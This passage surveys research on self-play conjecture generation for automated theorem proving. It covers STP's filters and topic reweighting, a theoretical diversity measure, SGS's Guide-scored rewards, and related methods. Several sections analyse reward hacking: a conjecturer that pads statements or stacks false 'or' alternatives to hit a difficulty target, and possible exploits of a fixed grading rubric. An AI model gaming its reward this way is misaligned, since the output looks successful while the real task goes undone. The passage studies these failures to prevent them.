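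The filter removes conjectures that are more padded than the others in their batch, which discourages the conjecturer from padding more than its current average. It cannot bring that average back down. A fixed threshold of 1 would have removed two conjectures from the first batch and four from the second, but a developer would have to choose the threshold, and a reasonable ratio for inequalities may be a poor one for number theory. The ratio also depends on how wordy the prover's proofs are, which changes during training.

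A relative cut removes a fifth of the batch even when no conjecture is padded. The conjectures it removes have proofs that are short relative to their statements, and some may be theorems with an unexpectedly neat argument.

### Reweighting towards unproved statements

In early experiments, Dong and Ma found that the conjectures became less varied. After several rounds, most were about algebraic manipulation, even when the input theorem came from number theory. Dong and Ma attribute this partly to LeanWorkbook, where a large share of the problems are inequalities. The filters described so far would not correct this, because each evaluates a conjecture on its own or by its score relative to the rest, without regard to topic.

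Dong and Ma's remedy is to weight the surviving conjectures in training so that their mix of topics resembles that of the statements still unproved. To compare the topics of two statements, they average the prover's internal representation of each statement over its text and compute the cosine similarity of the two averages. They expect this similarity to be high when the statements' proofs use similar techniques.

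They then choose the weights that minimise the Wasserstein distance between the conjectures and the unproved statements. This distance is the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other, where moving weight between dissimilar statements counts for more. Every unproved statement starts with the same weight. Since the weights on the conjectures are free, the minimum comes from moving all of each statement's weight to the most similar conjecture.

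Here is an example with three conjectures, four unproved statements and invented similarities:

| Unproved statement | Inequality A | Inequality B | Divisibility conjecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| First inequality | **0.90** | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Second inequality | **0.85** | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Divisibility problem | 0.30 | 0.20 | **0.80** |
| Remainder problem | 0.20 | 0.40 | **0.70** |
| Total weight received | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

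Each unproved statement contributes a weight of 1/4. Inequality A and the divisibility conjecture each receive the weight from two statements. Reweighting reduces the inequalities' share of the training weight from two thirds to half, which matches their share of the unproved statements. Inequality B gets no weight, although it is fairly close to both unproved inequalities, because A is closer. Near-duplicates therefore compete for the same weight, which limits what the conjecturer gains by writing many versions of one theorem.

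If one conjecture is the closest to hundreds of statements, this rule gives it a very large weight, which can make training unstable. So Dong and Ma stop adding weight to a conjecture once it has more than three times the average. With 1,000 conjectures and 1,000 unproved statements, a conjecture passes this limit at its fourth statement, and later statements go to their next-closest conjecture.

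The Lean run included small sets of validation problems from miniF2F and ProofNet, which had the same influence as any LeanWorkbook statement for the first 24 rounds. After that, the validation problems counted more, because each gave weight to its 128 closest conjectures instead of only one. This pushed the conjecturer towards the kind of problem that the benchmarks contain.

Similarity to an unproved statement is a rough measure of relevance, because two statements can be about the same topic without the proof of one helping with the other. If the unproved LeanWorkbook statements that Dong and Ma checked by hand are typical, most of the weight also comes from statements that cannot be proved. This may not do much harm, since a false inequality can still direct the conjecturer towards true ones, but the weights then reflect the topics of the collection's errors as well as those of its hard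 problems.

### What STP gained

After 48 rounds in Lean, Dong and Ma's STP had proved 28.5% of LeanWorkbook. The best earlier result was 13.2%, which InternLM2.5-StepProver reached with expert iteration. That system used a different model and searched for proofs one step at a time, so the difference between the two figures does not measure the value of STP's conjectures. For a fairer comparison, Dong and Ma also ran expert iteration from the same starting model. With the same number of generated proofs, STP proved more of LeanWorkbook than expert iteration did, and it also did better in Isabelle.

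The final prover also improved on its starting model outside LeanWorkbook. With 128 attempts per problem, it proved 61.2% of miniF2F test problems, up from 50.4%, and 19.5% of ProofNet test problems, up from 15.9%.

Dong and Ma also measured what the conjectures contributed to the last stage of training, in which they retrain the original model on proofs collected during self-play. They did this once with the proofs of conjectures and once without them:

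| Retrained on | miniF2F | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs of existing statements only | 58.3% | 17.4% |
| Proofs of existing statements and conjectures | 61.2% | 19.5% |

The conjectures added 2.9 points on miniF2F and 2.1 on ProofNet. These gains are larger than the margins of error, which are at most 0.7 points for each figure, so at least some of the conjectures were useful practice. The comparison may understate their value, because the proofs in the first row also came from a prover that had trained on conjectures.

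Neither result shows which filter mattered. Dong and Ma added the reweighting after seeing the drift towards algebra, but report no runs that remove the lemma condition, the elegance filter or the reweighting one at a time. Onda and colleagues list the drift towards particular topics among STP's remaining problems and doubt that the elegance filter fully captures elegance or relevance.

### When the set of proved theorems grows exponentially

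Chen and Li approach the same problem with mathematics instead of experiments. As before, the edges in their network join theorems with similar success rates. They say that a prover knows a theorem if it succeeds with probability at least p, where p is some fixed number such as 1/2. Each round of training then has three steps:

1. The prover trains on theorems with known proofs until it knows all but a small share ε of them.
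2. The conjecturer moves from each theorem to a randomly chosen neighbour.
3. The prover searches for proofs of the new theorems, and those it proves become the next training set.

The search in step 3 works because the success rates of neighbours differ by at most p/2. If p is 1/2, the prover succeeds at least a quarter of the time on any neighbour of a theorem it proves at least half the time. Sixteen attempts will then find a proof about 99% of the time.

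The number of known theorems grows exponentially if the network is infinite and every finite group of theorems has enough edges leading out of it. Specifically, the number of edges leaving a group must be at least 1/κ of the sum of its theorems' edge counts, where κ is the same constant for all groups.

A network of theorems arranged in a line, each with two neighbours, fails this condition. A stretch of 100 theorems has a total count of 200, but only the two edges at its ends lead out, and the fraction shrinks as the stretch gets longer. A branching network in which every theorem has three neighbours and no path returns to its start passes. A connected group of k theorems in this network has a total count of 3k and k + 2 edges leading out, so the fraction is always above 1/3 and κ can be 3.

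When the condition holds and the training error ε is below 1/(2κ²), the guaranteed number of known theorems grows in every round by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{1-\epsilon}{1-\frac{1}{2\kappa^2}}\right)^2.$$

For the branching network, the error must be below 1/18, or about 5.6%. With an error of 1%, the guaranteed number grows by about 9.9% per round and doubles every seven or eight rounds, though the actual number could grow faster.

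This result requires no filter for novelty, relevance or elegance, but the theorems it counts may all be closely related.

### A measure of diversity

Chen and Li measure variety by counting the theorems within τ steps of one the prover knows, where τ is a small number the developer chooses. They think of these as theorems the prover could reach with τ steps of reasoning.

A training program can't easily count such theorems, so they also define a score for the training set. Let D be the distribution of training theorems, and let D_τ(x) be the chance of ending at theorem x after starting from D and taking τ random steps. Let π(x) be the share of its time that a very long random walk spends at x. The score is

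$$\mathrm{Div}_\tau(D) = \frac{1}{\sum_x D_\tau(x)^2/\pi(x)}.$$

It is highest, at 1, when the random steps spread the training theorems over the network just as a long walk would. It falls when the theorems stay bunched in one region.

In an example network of six theorems, A1, A2 and A3 form one triangle, B1, B2 and B3 form another, and a single edge joins A3 to B3. A long random walk spends 3/14 of its time at each of A3 and B3, which have three edges each, and 2/14 at each of the others. We can compare a training set split equally between A1 and A2 with one split equally between A1 and B1.

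| Training theorems | Theorems within one step | Score with τ = 0 | Score with τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 and A2 | 3 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| A1 and B1 | 6 | 0.29 | 0.69 |

After one random step from A1 or A2, the chances are 1/4 for A1, 1/4 for A2 and 1/2 for A3. The sum in the formula is then

$$\frac{(1/4)^2}{2/14}+\frac{(1/4)^2}{2/14}+\frac{(1/2)^2}{3/14}\approx 2.04,$$

and its reciprocal is 0.49. From A1 or B1, the step leads to A2, A3, B2 or B3 with a chance of 1/4 each. The sum is 1.46, which gives 0.69.

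With τ = 0 there is no random step, and the two training sets get the same score because each consists of two theorems with two edges. The random step makes the score depend on which theorems are close together. Chen and Li prove that a high score guarantees a large number of theorems within τ steps if the prover has learned its training set. In this example the guarantee is weak. The lower bounds are 2.3 theorems for the first set and 3.2 for the second, while the true numbers are 3 and 6.

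The score can also be used to design a better conjecturer, which chooses neighbours with probabilities that make the score as high as possible, rather than at random. Neighbours that lead to the same places split the probability between them, so the conjecturer moves more often to a neighbour that leads somewhere else.

The effect can be large when clusters are dense. Suppose each cluster has 1,000 theorems, all neighbours of one another, and every theorem also has one neighbour in each of four other clusters. A random step has a 4/1,003 chance of leaving the cluster, or about 1 in 250. The improved conjecturer treats the 999 neighbours in its own cluster almost as a single neighbour, so about four in five of its steps leave the cluster. Chen and Li prove this for networks with a very regular arrangement of clusters, and think it plausible but have no proof for other clustered networks.

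This resembles STP's reweighting, since both reduce the weight of crowded regions. STP uses a list of unproved statements for direction, whereas Chen and Li's conjecturer needs only the network.

### What the theory assumes

The exponential growth depends on how many edges lead out of every finite set of theorems. Nobody has measured this for any collection of Lean theorems, and Chen and Li do not train a prover to find out what the real network looks like. Their concrete example of a theorem network doesn't meet the condition. It consists of statements that a certain equation in a cyclic group has a solution. Each statement has two neighbours, and together the statements form one large ring. Only two edges lead out of a long stretch of the ring, as with the line of theorems above.

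The theory also lets the conjecturer list all the neighbours of a theorem, which language models cannot do, and every neighbour of a known theorem is provable. When a language model makes a small change to a theorem, the result is often false. The earlier example `sq_gt` became false just because the translator left out one condition.

Chen and Li acknowledge two further limits of their conjecturer. It follows the same rules however strong the prover becomes, while STP's pass-rate window moves with the prover. The conjecturer also works from only one theorem at a time, so it cannot combine "X implies Y" and "Y implies Z" into "X implies Z", a common way to get a new result.

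The diversity score may also fail to detect complexity inflation. Adding one easy fact to a theorem may change every prover's success rate only slightly, which would make the longer theorem a neighbour of the shorter one. Each further fact may add another step, so after fourteen additions the theorem may be many steps from the original. Because the score depends only on the edges between neighbours, it could count this chain of padded statements as novel.

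## Scoring conjectures by their use for unsolved problems

A conjecture can pass all of STP's filters without helping the prover solve any problem it has failed on. Self-Guided Self-Play (SGS), a method by Bailey and colleagues, makes that help part of the reward. The conjecturer writes each conjecture for a specific unsolved problem, and a language model called the Guide scores how useful the conjecture would be for solving that problem.

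SGS works on a fixed set of Lean statements, called targets. The prover, the conjecturer and the Guide all start as copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a prover with 7 billion parameters. One round has five steps:

1. The prover attempts the targets, eight times each.
2. For each target that remains unsolved, the conjecturer writes one conjecture.
3. The prover makes eight attempts at each conjecture, and Lean checks every proof.
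4. The Guide scores each conjecture against its target.
5. The prover trains on accepted proofs of targets and conjectures, and the conjecturer trains on its reward.

The conjecturer's prompt contains the target and asks for a lemma or related theorem that is simpler to prove and would help prove the target. The prompt rules out copies of the target and versions that only rename its variables or hypotheses. The Guide was first trained on 2,048 example outputs from GPT-4.1 mini so that it would reliably answer in the right format, and its weights stayed fixed after that.

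### Difficulty multiplied by usefulness

Let s be a conjecture's pass rate over the eight attempts. The difficulty term is

$$R_{\text{solve}} = \begin{cases} 1 - s & \text{if } s > 0 \text{ and the conjecture is not among the easiest 30\% of its batch,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The Guide gives three grades. Relevance r runs from 0 to 5, where 5 means that proving the conjecture would make the target dramatically easier. Complexity k runs from 0, for a single clear conclusion, to 4, for a tangle of largely unrelated clauses. Redundancy d is 1 if the conjecture has unnecessary hypotheses and 0 if it has none. The grades combine into

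$$R_{\text{guide}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } k \ge 3, \\ r + (2 - k) + (1 - d) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

so the highest possible score is 8. The conjecturer's reward is the product of the two terms. The training program then rescales the rewards in each batch so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1.

For an example, take as the target the fact that the fourth power of an odd integer leaves remainder 1 on division by 16, and suppose that the prover has not yet proved it. The proof is short if one knows that odd squares leave remainder 1 on division by 8. Since n⁴ − 1 = (n² − 1)(n² + 1), the first factor is a multiple of 8 and the second is even. Here are three conjectures that a model might write for this target:

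```lean
theorem useful (n : ℤ) (h : Odd n) : n ^ 2 % 8 = 1 := sorry

theorem hidden (n : ℤ) (h : Odd n) :
    n ^ 3 = n + 5 ∨ n ^ 2 % 8 = 1 ∨ n % 7 = 2 ∨ n ^ 5 < n := sorry

theorem clean : (2 : ℤ) + 2 = 4 := sorry
```

The table applies the rubric by hand and uses invented pass rates. It gives the rewards before rescaling.

| Conjecture | Relevance | Complexity | Redundancy | Guide score | Pass rate | Difficulty term | Reward |
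|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `useful` | 5 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 2/8 | 0.75 | 6 |
| `hidden` | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 0.875 | 0 |
| `clean` | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 8/8 | 0 | 0 |

With the difficulty term alone, `hidden` would get a higher reward than `useful`. The Guide's score removes `hidden` because its conclusion has four mostly unrelated alternatives. The score cannot remove `clean`, which gets the lowest possible relevance but still scores 3 out of 8, with two points for its simple conclusion and one for having no unnecessary hypotheses. Only the difficulty term reduces its reward to zero.

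A copy of the target would also get a relevance of 0 and keep up to 3 points. But since the prover has failed to prove the target, it will usually fail on the copy too, and the copy then earns nothing.

The points for tidiness matter more for theorems of medium difficulty. A tidy, nontrivial theorem that is unrelated to the target gets a relevance of 1 and a Guide score of 4. If the prover proves it once in eight attempts, it gets 3.5. An ideal lemma that the prover proves five times in eight gets at most 3. The product can therefore be higher for a hard, irrelevant theorem than for an easier one that would help.

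### The baseline and the fitted curve

Bailey and colleagues ran SGS on D_3k, their set of 3,323 machine-translated problems. They measured the cumulative solve rate, the share of targets the prover has proved at least once.

For comparison, they trained the same prover on the targets without any conjectures. They tried three training methods with four learning rates each and kept the best one as the baseline. The baseline trains on accepted proofs but skips statements the prover proves in more than half of its attempts. Expert iteration, one of the other two methods, stalled late in training because the prover found almost no new proofs to learn from.

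No run lasted long enough to reach its limit, so they also estimated the limit by fitting a curve:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

Here C is the number of outputs the models have generated, used as a proxy for compute, and R₀ is the first measured solve rate. C_mid is the value of C at which the curve has completed half its rise, and B controls how steeply it rises. A, the parameter of interest, is the ceiling the solve rate would approach with unlimited compute. The fit leaves out the first 100,000 generations, where the solve rate climbs unusually fast.

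### What the conjecturer wrote without the Guide

In one run, Bailey and colleagues removed the Guide's score and rewarded the conjecturer for difficulty alone. After about 4 million generations, the conjecturer began to write many more provable conjectures, and the conclusions of its conjectures became long lists of alternatives joined by "or". The share of conjectures that ended in such a disjunction passed 80% and levelled off near 100%, compared with below 10% among the targets. The average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the usual length in D_3k. In the run with the Guide, both measures stayed close to those of the targets.

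In the run without the Guide, the prover had more provable conjectures to train on but solved fewer targets. A developer who judged the conjecturer by how much usable training data it produced would have picked the less effective version.

The conjecturer's prompt still included an unsolved target throughout this run, but asking for a useful lemma did not prevent complexity inflation once the reward favoured it.

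### Why "or" satisfies a difficulty target

To prove "A or B", a prover needs to prove only one of the two. This gives a conjecturer two advantages.

One advantage of joining clauses with "or" is that the conjecture is less likely to be false, and false conjectures earn no reward. Suppose that each clause the conjecturer writes is true half of the time, independently of the others. Four clauses joined with "and" are then true about 6% of the time, while four joined with "or" are true about 94% of the time. Adding clauses with "and" can also lower the pass rate, as with the fourteen easy facts, but each added clause could make the whole conjecture false, which an added "or" clause cannot do.

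The other advantage is that alternatives can hide an easy fact. A Lean proof of a disjunction often commits to one alternative and then proves it. Suppose that only one of k alternatives is provable, that the prover picks one at random, and that it always succeeds when it picks correctly. Its pass rate is then 1/k. Over eight attempts, and ignoring the cut of the easiest 30%, the average difficulty term is (1 − 1/k) − (1 − 1/k)⁸:

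| Alternatives | Pass rate | Average difficulty term |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 4 | 25% | 0.65 |
| 8 | 12.5% | 0.53 |
| 16 | 6.25% | 0.34 |

Three false alternatives thus turn a fact that the prover always proves into a conjecture with nearly the best possible difficulty.

A good prover would rule out obviously false alternatives, so to keep the pass rate low, the conjecturer has to make them plausible, or too long for the prover to sort out easily. This may be why the conclusions grew longer along with the disjunctions. More of the conjectures may have been provable because a disjunction is true if any one of its alternatives is true. The prover gets some practice in choosing between alternatives, but it learns no new mathematics.

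### Removing the target or freezing the conjecturer

Bailey and colleagues also tested two simpler conjecturers. One receives a target but never trains. The other trains on the difficulty term and, instead of a target, receives a fixed request for an interesting theorem from a random area of mathematics.

| Version | Conjecturer sees a target | Guide's score in the reward | Conjecturer trains | Targets solved |
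|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full SGS | Yes | Yes | Yes | Most; fitted ceiling 67.1% |
| No Guide | Yes | No | Yes | Fitted ceiling 65.5% |
| Frozen conjecturer | Yes | No | No | Fewer than without the Guide, but more than the baseline |
| No target | No | No | Yes | No more than the baseline |

The conjecturer that saw no target wrote many theorems of suitable difficulty, but practice on them did not help the prover solve more targets. This version also lacks the Guide, so it should be compared with the second row, which has the same reward but includes a target in the prompt. Of the two, only the version with the target beat the baseline. In these experiments, most of the benefit came from showing the conjecturer an unsolved problem, and the Guide added a smaller amount.

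Freezing the conjecturer is an easy way to protect against inflation, because a frozen model cannot learn to exploit its reward. AlphaProof also used a fixed model to write its variants. However, a fixed model keeps drawing from the same range of conjectures, which the prover soon learns to prove. As training went on, fewer of the conjectures were hard enough to train on. Once none are left, the method is the same as the baseline.

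### How much the Guide added

The fitted ceiling for SGS was 7% above the baseline's, a difference far larger than the error in the fit. SGS passed the baseline's ceiling in fewer than 80 rounds.

The evidence for the Guide itself is weaker. To see how stable the fitted ceiling was, Bailey and colleagues refitted the SGS curve 100 times, each time on a random half of the data. The ceiling varied with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, and they warn against drawing conclusions from smaller differences. The gap between 67.1% and 65.5% is 1.6 points, but both numbers are estimates. If the second fit is as uncertain as the first and the errors are independent, the gap has a standard deviation of

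$$\sqrt{1.1^2 + 1.1^2} \approx 1.6 \text{ points},$$

which is as large as the gap. In another check, leaving out the last 30% of the SGS data lowered the fitted ceiling by 1.6%. Neither check covers the variation between one training run and the next.

SGS with the Guide was ahead at every point in training, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because a cumulative solve rate never falls and an early lead therefore tends to persist. But the conjecturer without the Guide began to collapse only after about 4 million generations, so the harm might grow in a longer run. The Guide clearly changed what the conjecturer wrote. Its effect on the number of solved problems could be small, or the runs may have been too short to show it.

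The baseline left 1,346 targets unsolved after 4 million generations. SGS solved almost 10% of these, or roughly 130, after 8 million. The longer run explains part of this gain. Selecting problems that the baseline had missed may explain some of it too, because a second baseline run would probably solve a few of them. But SGS made steady progress on these targets from the start, so the extra compute is unlikely to explain all of the gain.

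Bailey and colleagues also ran STP's published code on the same targets. STP was ahead at first, but SGS overtook it at about 1 million generations. The STP run used different hardware, a batch size of 64 instead of 32, and the learning rate that had worked best for expert iteration. The comparison is between two complete systems, so it is impossible to tell from it which of their many differences mattered.

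After 6.3 million generations, the 7-billion-parameter prover had solved more targets than the 671-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solves in four attempts at each. Four attempts at each of the 3,323 targets come to about 13,300 generations, so the smaller model had used more than 470 times as many. It had also trained on those targets. Training on them is legitimate when the aim is to solve a given list of problems, since Lean checks every proof, but the result is weak evidence of how the two models would compare on new problems.

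The prover trained on more of the conjectures written for a target as it came closer to solving that target, which is some further evidence that the conjectures were useful. One would expect this if the conjectures served as stepping stones, but also if the prover was simply getting better at the topic, since a better prover would prove both the target and more of the related conjectures.

### When the prover loses variety

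The conjecturer's reward also depends on how the prover trains. In another experiment, Bailey and colleagues trained the SGS prover with CISPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores each attempt against the other attempts at the same statement. The fitted ceiling was essentially the same as for CISPO without conjectures.

They trace the failure to entropy, which measures how unpredictable the prover's next token is. A prover with low entropy writes nearly the same proof every time. Entropy fell quickly under CISPO, and the pass rates clustered at 0 and 1, where the difficulty term is zero, so the conjecturer received almost no reward and did not learn.

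Suppose, for example, that there are two natural ways to try to prove a conjecture and only one works. If the prover tries each of them half of the time, eight attempts will include both successes and failures more than 99% of the time, and the conjecturer will usually get some reward. If training makes the prover choose the same one 99% of the time, all eight attempts will use it about 92% of the time. The measured pass rate is then 0 or 1 and the reward is zero, even though the conjecture is the same and just as useful for practice.

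With the baseline's training rule, the prover's entropy stayed stable during SGS and the conjecturer kept learning. The rule skips statements that the prover already proves most of the time, so it does not keep reinforcing approaches that already work. The conjectures may also help keep entropy stable, because entropy declined when the same rule trained a prover on the targets alone. Bailey and colleagues suggest that CISPO could still work with an added reward for entropy or a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

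### What the Guide can miss

Bailey and colleagues wrote the Guide's rubric by hand and adjusted it after inspecting conjectures that had gone wrong. Those adjustments show in the two complexity levels that reduce the score to zero, which single out unrelated clauses joined by "or" and deeply nested logic. It is therefore unsurprising that the final conjecturer wrote few disjunctions. The counts show that the Guide stops a known kind of inflation, but not that it would stop a new kind.

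The rubric may have a gap for long conjunctions, since it allows three or four related facts joined by "and" at complexity 2 but has no level for a longer list. If the Guide put a conjunction of fourteen easy facts about odd numbers at that level and gave it a relevance of 3, it would score 4 out of 8. With a pass rate of 23%, the reward before rescaling would be about 3, half of what `useful` received. Unnecessary hypotheses are penalized even less, since the rubric deducts one point no matter how many there are.

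The Guide is also fixed while the conjecturer keeps training against it, so it could lose its value in the same way as a consistency judge. Bailey and colleagues found no collapse during their runs, but the two features they tracked, length and disjunctions, are closely tied to what the rubric penalises. A conjecturer could have learned to write simple lemmas that only look relevant and still passed both checks.

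Relevance is the hardest of the three grades to verify. The Guide has to estimate what a proof would need, but it starts from the same 7-billion-parameter model that has failed to prove the target. If the target is false, as some machine-translated targets may be, no lemma can help prove it, but the Guide can still give high scores to lemmas on the same subject.

One could test usefulness more directly by adding the conjecture to the target as an extra hypothesis and letting the prover try again. This would take a lot of compute, and it would give no information if the prover still could not prove the target. A copy of the target would also pass the test. Bailey and colleagues propose training the Guide instead, for instance by labelling a conjecture as good if the prover solved its target soon afterwards. They expect the hardest problems to require this training, because the kind of lemma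 that helps will change as the prover improves.

Chen and Li would avoid using a judge. Their improved conjecturer has to identify neighbouring theorems from which short random walks tend to end in the same region, and they prove that a model trained with a method called contrastive learning can estimate this. The model learns to represent each theorem as a list of numbers, with similar lists for theorems whose walks end in the same region. Nobody would need to write a rubric, but the measure rewards variety regardless of whether a conjecture helps with any particular unsolved problem.

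### Unsolved programming problems as goalposts

Other researchers have tied generated problems to outside material in programming and in ordinary-language mathematics. The system most similar to SGS is *GASP* (Jana, Sancaktar and colleagues, 2026). Its researchers collected 146 "goalposts", programming problems that a 7-billion-parameter model had never solved in 100 attempts, even after several rounds of ordinary reinforcement learning.

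The model first sees a goalpost and writes an easier variant, the "lemma". It then sees only the lemma and writes a harder variant, the "lift". With p as the pass rate, the rewards are

$$r_{\text{lemma}} = [4p(1-p)]^5 \quad \text{for } 0.3 \le p \le 0.7,$$

$$r_{\text{lift}} = 10p\left(\frac{1-p}{0.9}\right)^9 \quad \text{for } 0.1 \le p \le 0.5,$$

and −0.5 outside those ranges. The lemma's reward peaks at a pass rate of 0.5 and the lift's at 0.1. A lift with a pass rate of 0.3 earns only 0.31, so the formula pushes strongly towards hard problems. The system also rejects a new problem if it is too similar to an earlier one. Without this filter, some runs collapsed to a narrow range of problems.

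Over three training runs, the model solved 11 of the 146 goalposts at some point. The runs solved 6, 3 and 3, so only one goalpost was solved in more than one run. Later checkpoints also often failed on goalposts that earlier ones had solved. This suggests that luck played a large part in which goalposts the model solved. Still, a version that skipped the lemmas and asked directly for hard variants solved only 2, which suggests that the lemmas help.

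On a separate set of programming problems, the model solved 33.7% within 20 attempts, compared with 31.2% for Absolute Zero, which uses no goalposts, and 33.1% for ordinary reinforcement learning on real problems. With guidance, self-play thus did about as well as training on real problems.

Jana and colleagues do not check whether a lemma or a lift is related to its goalpost. In one of their examples, the goalpost is to find how far a man in iron armour can move on a grid with magnets that stop him when he is next to them. The lemma is to find the largest open region in a maze, which captures part of the problem. The lift then adds diagonal moves and "complex patterns of walls", neither of which involves the magnets. They report that models often make a problem harder by adding constraints and tend to copy the original's story instead of its underlying idea. Since models may be better at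 judging such problems than at writing them, Jana and colleagues suggest adding a judge to the reward, as SGS does.

They also describe SOAR, a 2026 method that rewards the problem-writer for the solver's measured improvement on a set of hard problems. This comes closest to rewarding actual usefulness. They point out that the signal is sparse or noisy when the problems are extremely hard, and that each measurement requires a separate round of training.

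### Documents and human examples

Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SPICE*, used documents in place of unsolved problems. Their Challenger reads one of 20,000 documents and writes a question whose answer is in the text, and the Reasoner answers without seeing the document. The Challenger's reward is highest when half of the Reasoner's answers are correct. The average accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter model on a range of benchmarks was 43.9% with the documents and 40.7% without them.

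The choice of difficulty target mattered about as much. Liu and colleagues compared four targets, and the averages ranged from 40.7% for Absolute Zero's rule to 44.9% for their own. The two rules that peak at a pass rate of 1/2 did best. These results come from one model on general questions, so they are only a weak guide to the right target for theorems.

The documents provide a correct answer to mark against, but a theorem prover already gets that from the proof assistant. A Lean conjecturer would benefit more from the variety of topics in the documents.

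*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) adds human-written questions to R-Zero. Its system, R-Few, puts up to five of them in each Challenger prompt, drawn from a pool of about 2,300 or 11,600 questions (1% or 5% of a collection of 232,000). With an 8-billion-parameter model, R-Zero averaged 53.7 on nine benchmarks, while R-Few averaged 55.1 with the smaller pool and 56.7 with the larger. The Solver also trains on the human-written questions, so the gain does not come only from the Challenger writing better questions.

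Yu and colleagues also found much the same inflation in ordinary-language questions that Bailey and colleagues found in Lean. R-Zero's questions grew far longer during training. Their variety, measured by the number of distinct word pairs, fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 steps and then recovered. The recovery was misleading, because a longer text contains more distinct word pairs even if its content is no more varied. R-Few's questions remained stable in length and variety.

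Measuring the questions' difficulty did not reveal the problem. Yu and colleagues gave questions from different stages of training to the same untrained model, and the later questions were harder for both systems. They attribute the increase in difficulty in R-Zero mainly to length.

| System | Outside material | Where it enters | Reward measures relevance to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGS | Unsolved Lean statements | Conjecturer's prompt and reward | Yes |
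| GASP | Unsolved programming problems | Prompt for the easier variant | No |
| SPICE | Documents | Challenger's prompt and the correct answer | No |
| R-Few | Human-written questions | Challenger's prompt and Solver's training | No |

GASP, SPICE and R-Few guide the writer by putting outside material in its prompt, and they reward it mainly for difficulty. SGS without the Guide does the same, and its conjecturer collapsed into disjunctions. R-Few's question length stayed stable, so this collapse is not inevitable. Several varied examples may prevent it better than one target does, but R-Few and SGS differ in too many ways to be sure.

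### Attempts to repeat the result

Bailey and colleagues published their targets and code, with separate scripts for full SGS and each of the three versions in the ablation table. The code runs on a single machine with eight H200 GPUs, which many research groups can access. The list of scripts has no separate entry for the main baseline or the STP comparison.

*CompassPlay* (2026) is the closest later work to a replication. It uses the same 3,323 targets, the same 7-billion-parameter model and an adapted version of the SGS code. It compares the SGS reward with several others, including the difficulty term alone, and with a conjecturer that is never trained. However, its conjecturer starts from targets that the prover has already solved, whereas SGS starts from unsolved ones, and this difference separated success from failure in Bailey and colleagues' ablations. Each method had only one run,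 so the experiment cannot settle whether the Guide's 1.6 points were real.

*CompassPlay* proposes a reward that needs no judge. Training on a proof shifts the prover's weights in a direction, and the method compares the direction for a new conjecture with the direction for a verified proof of the solved target it came from. The closer the two directions, the higher the reward. A copy of the solved target would match perfectly, so this reward on its own favours near-duplicates. A second version multiplies the reward by a novelty score.
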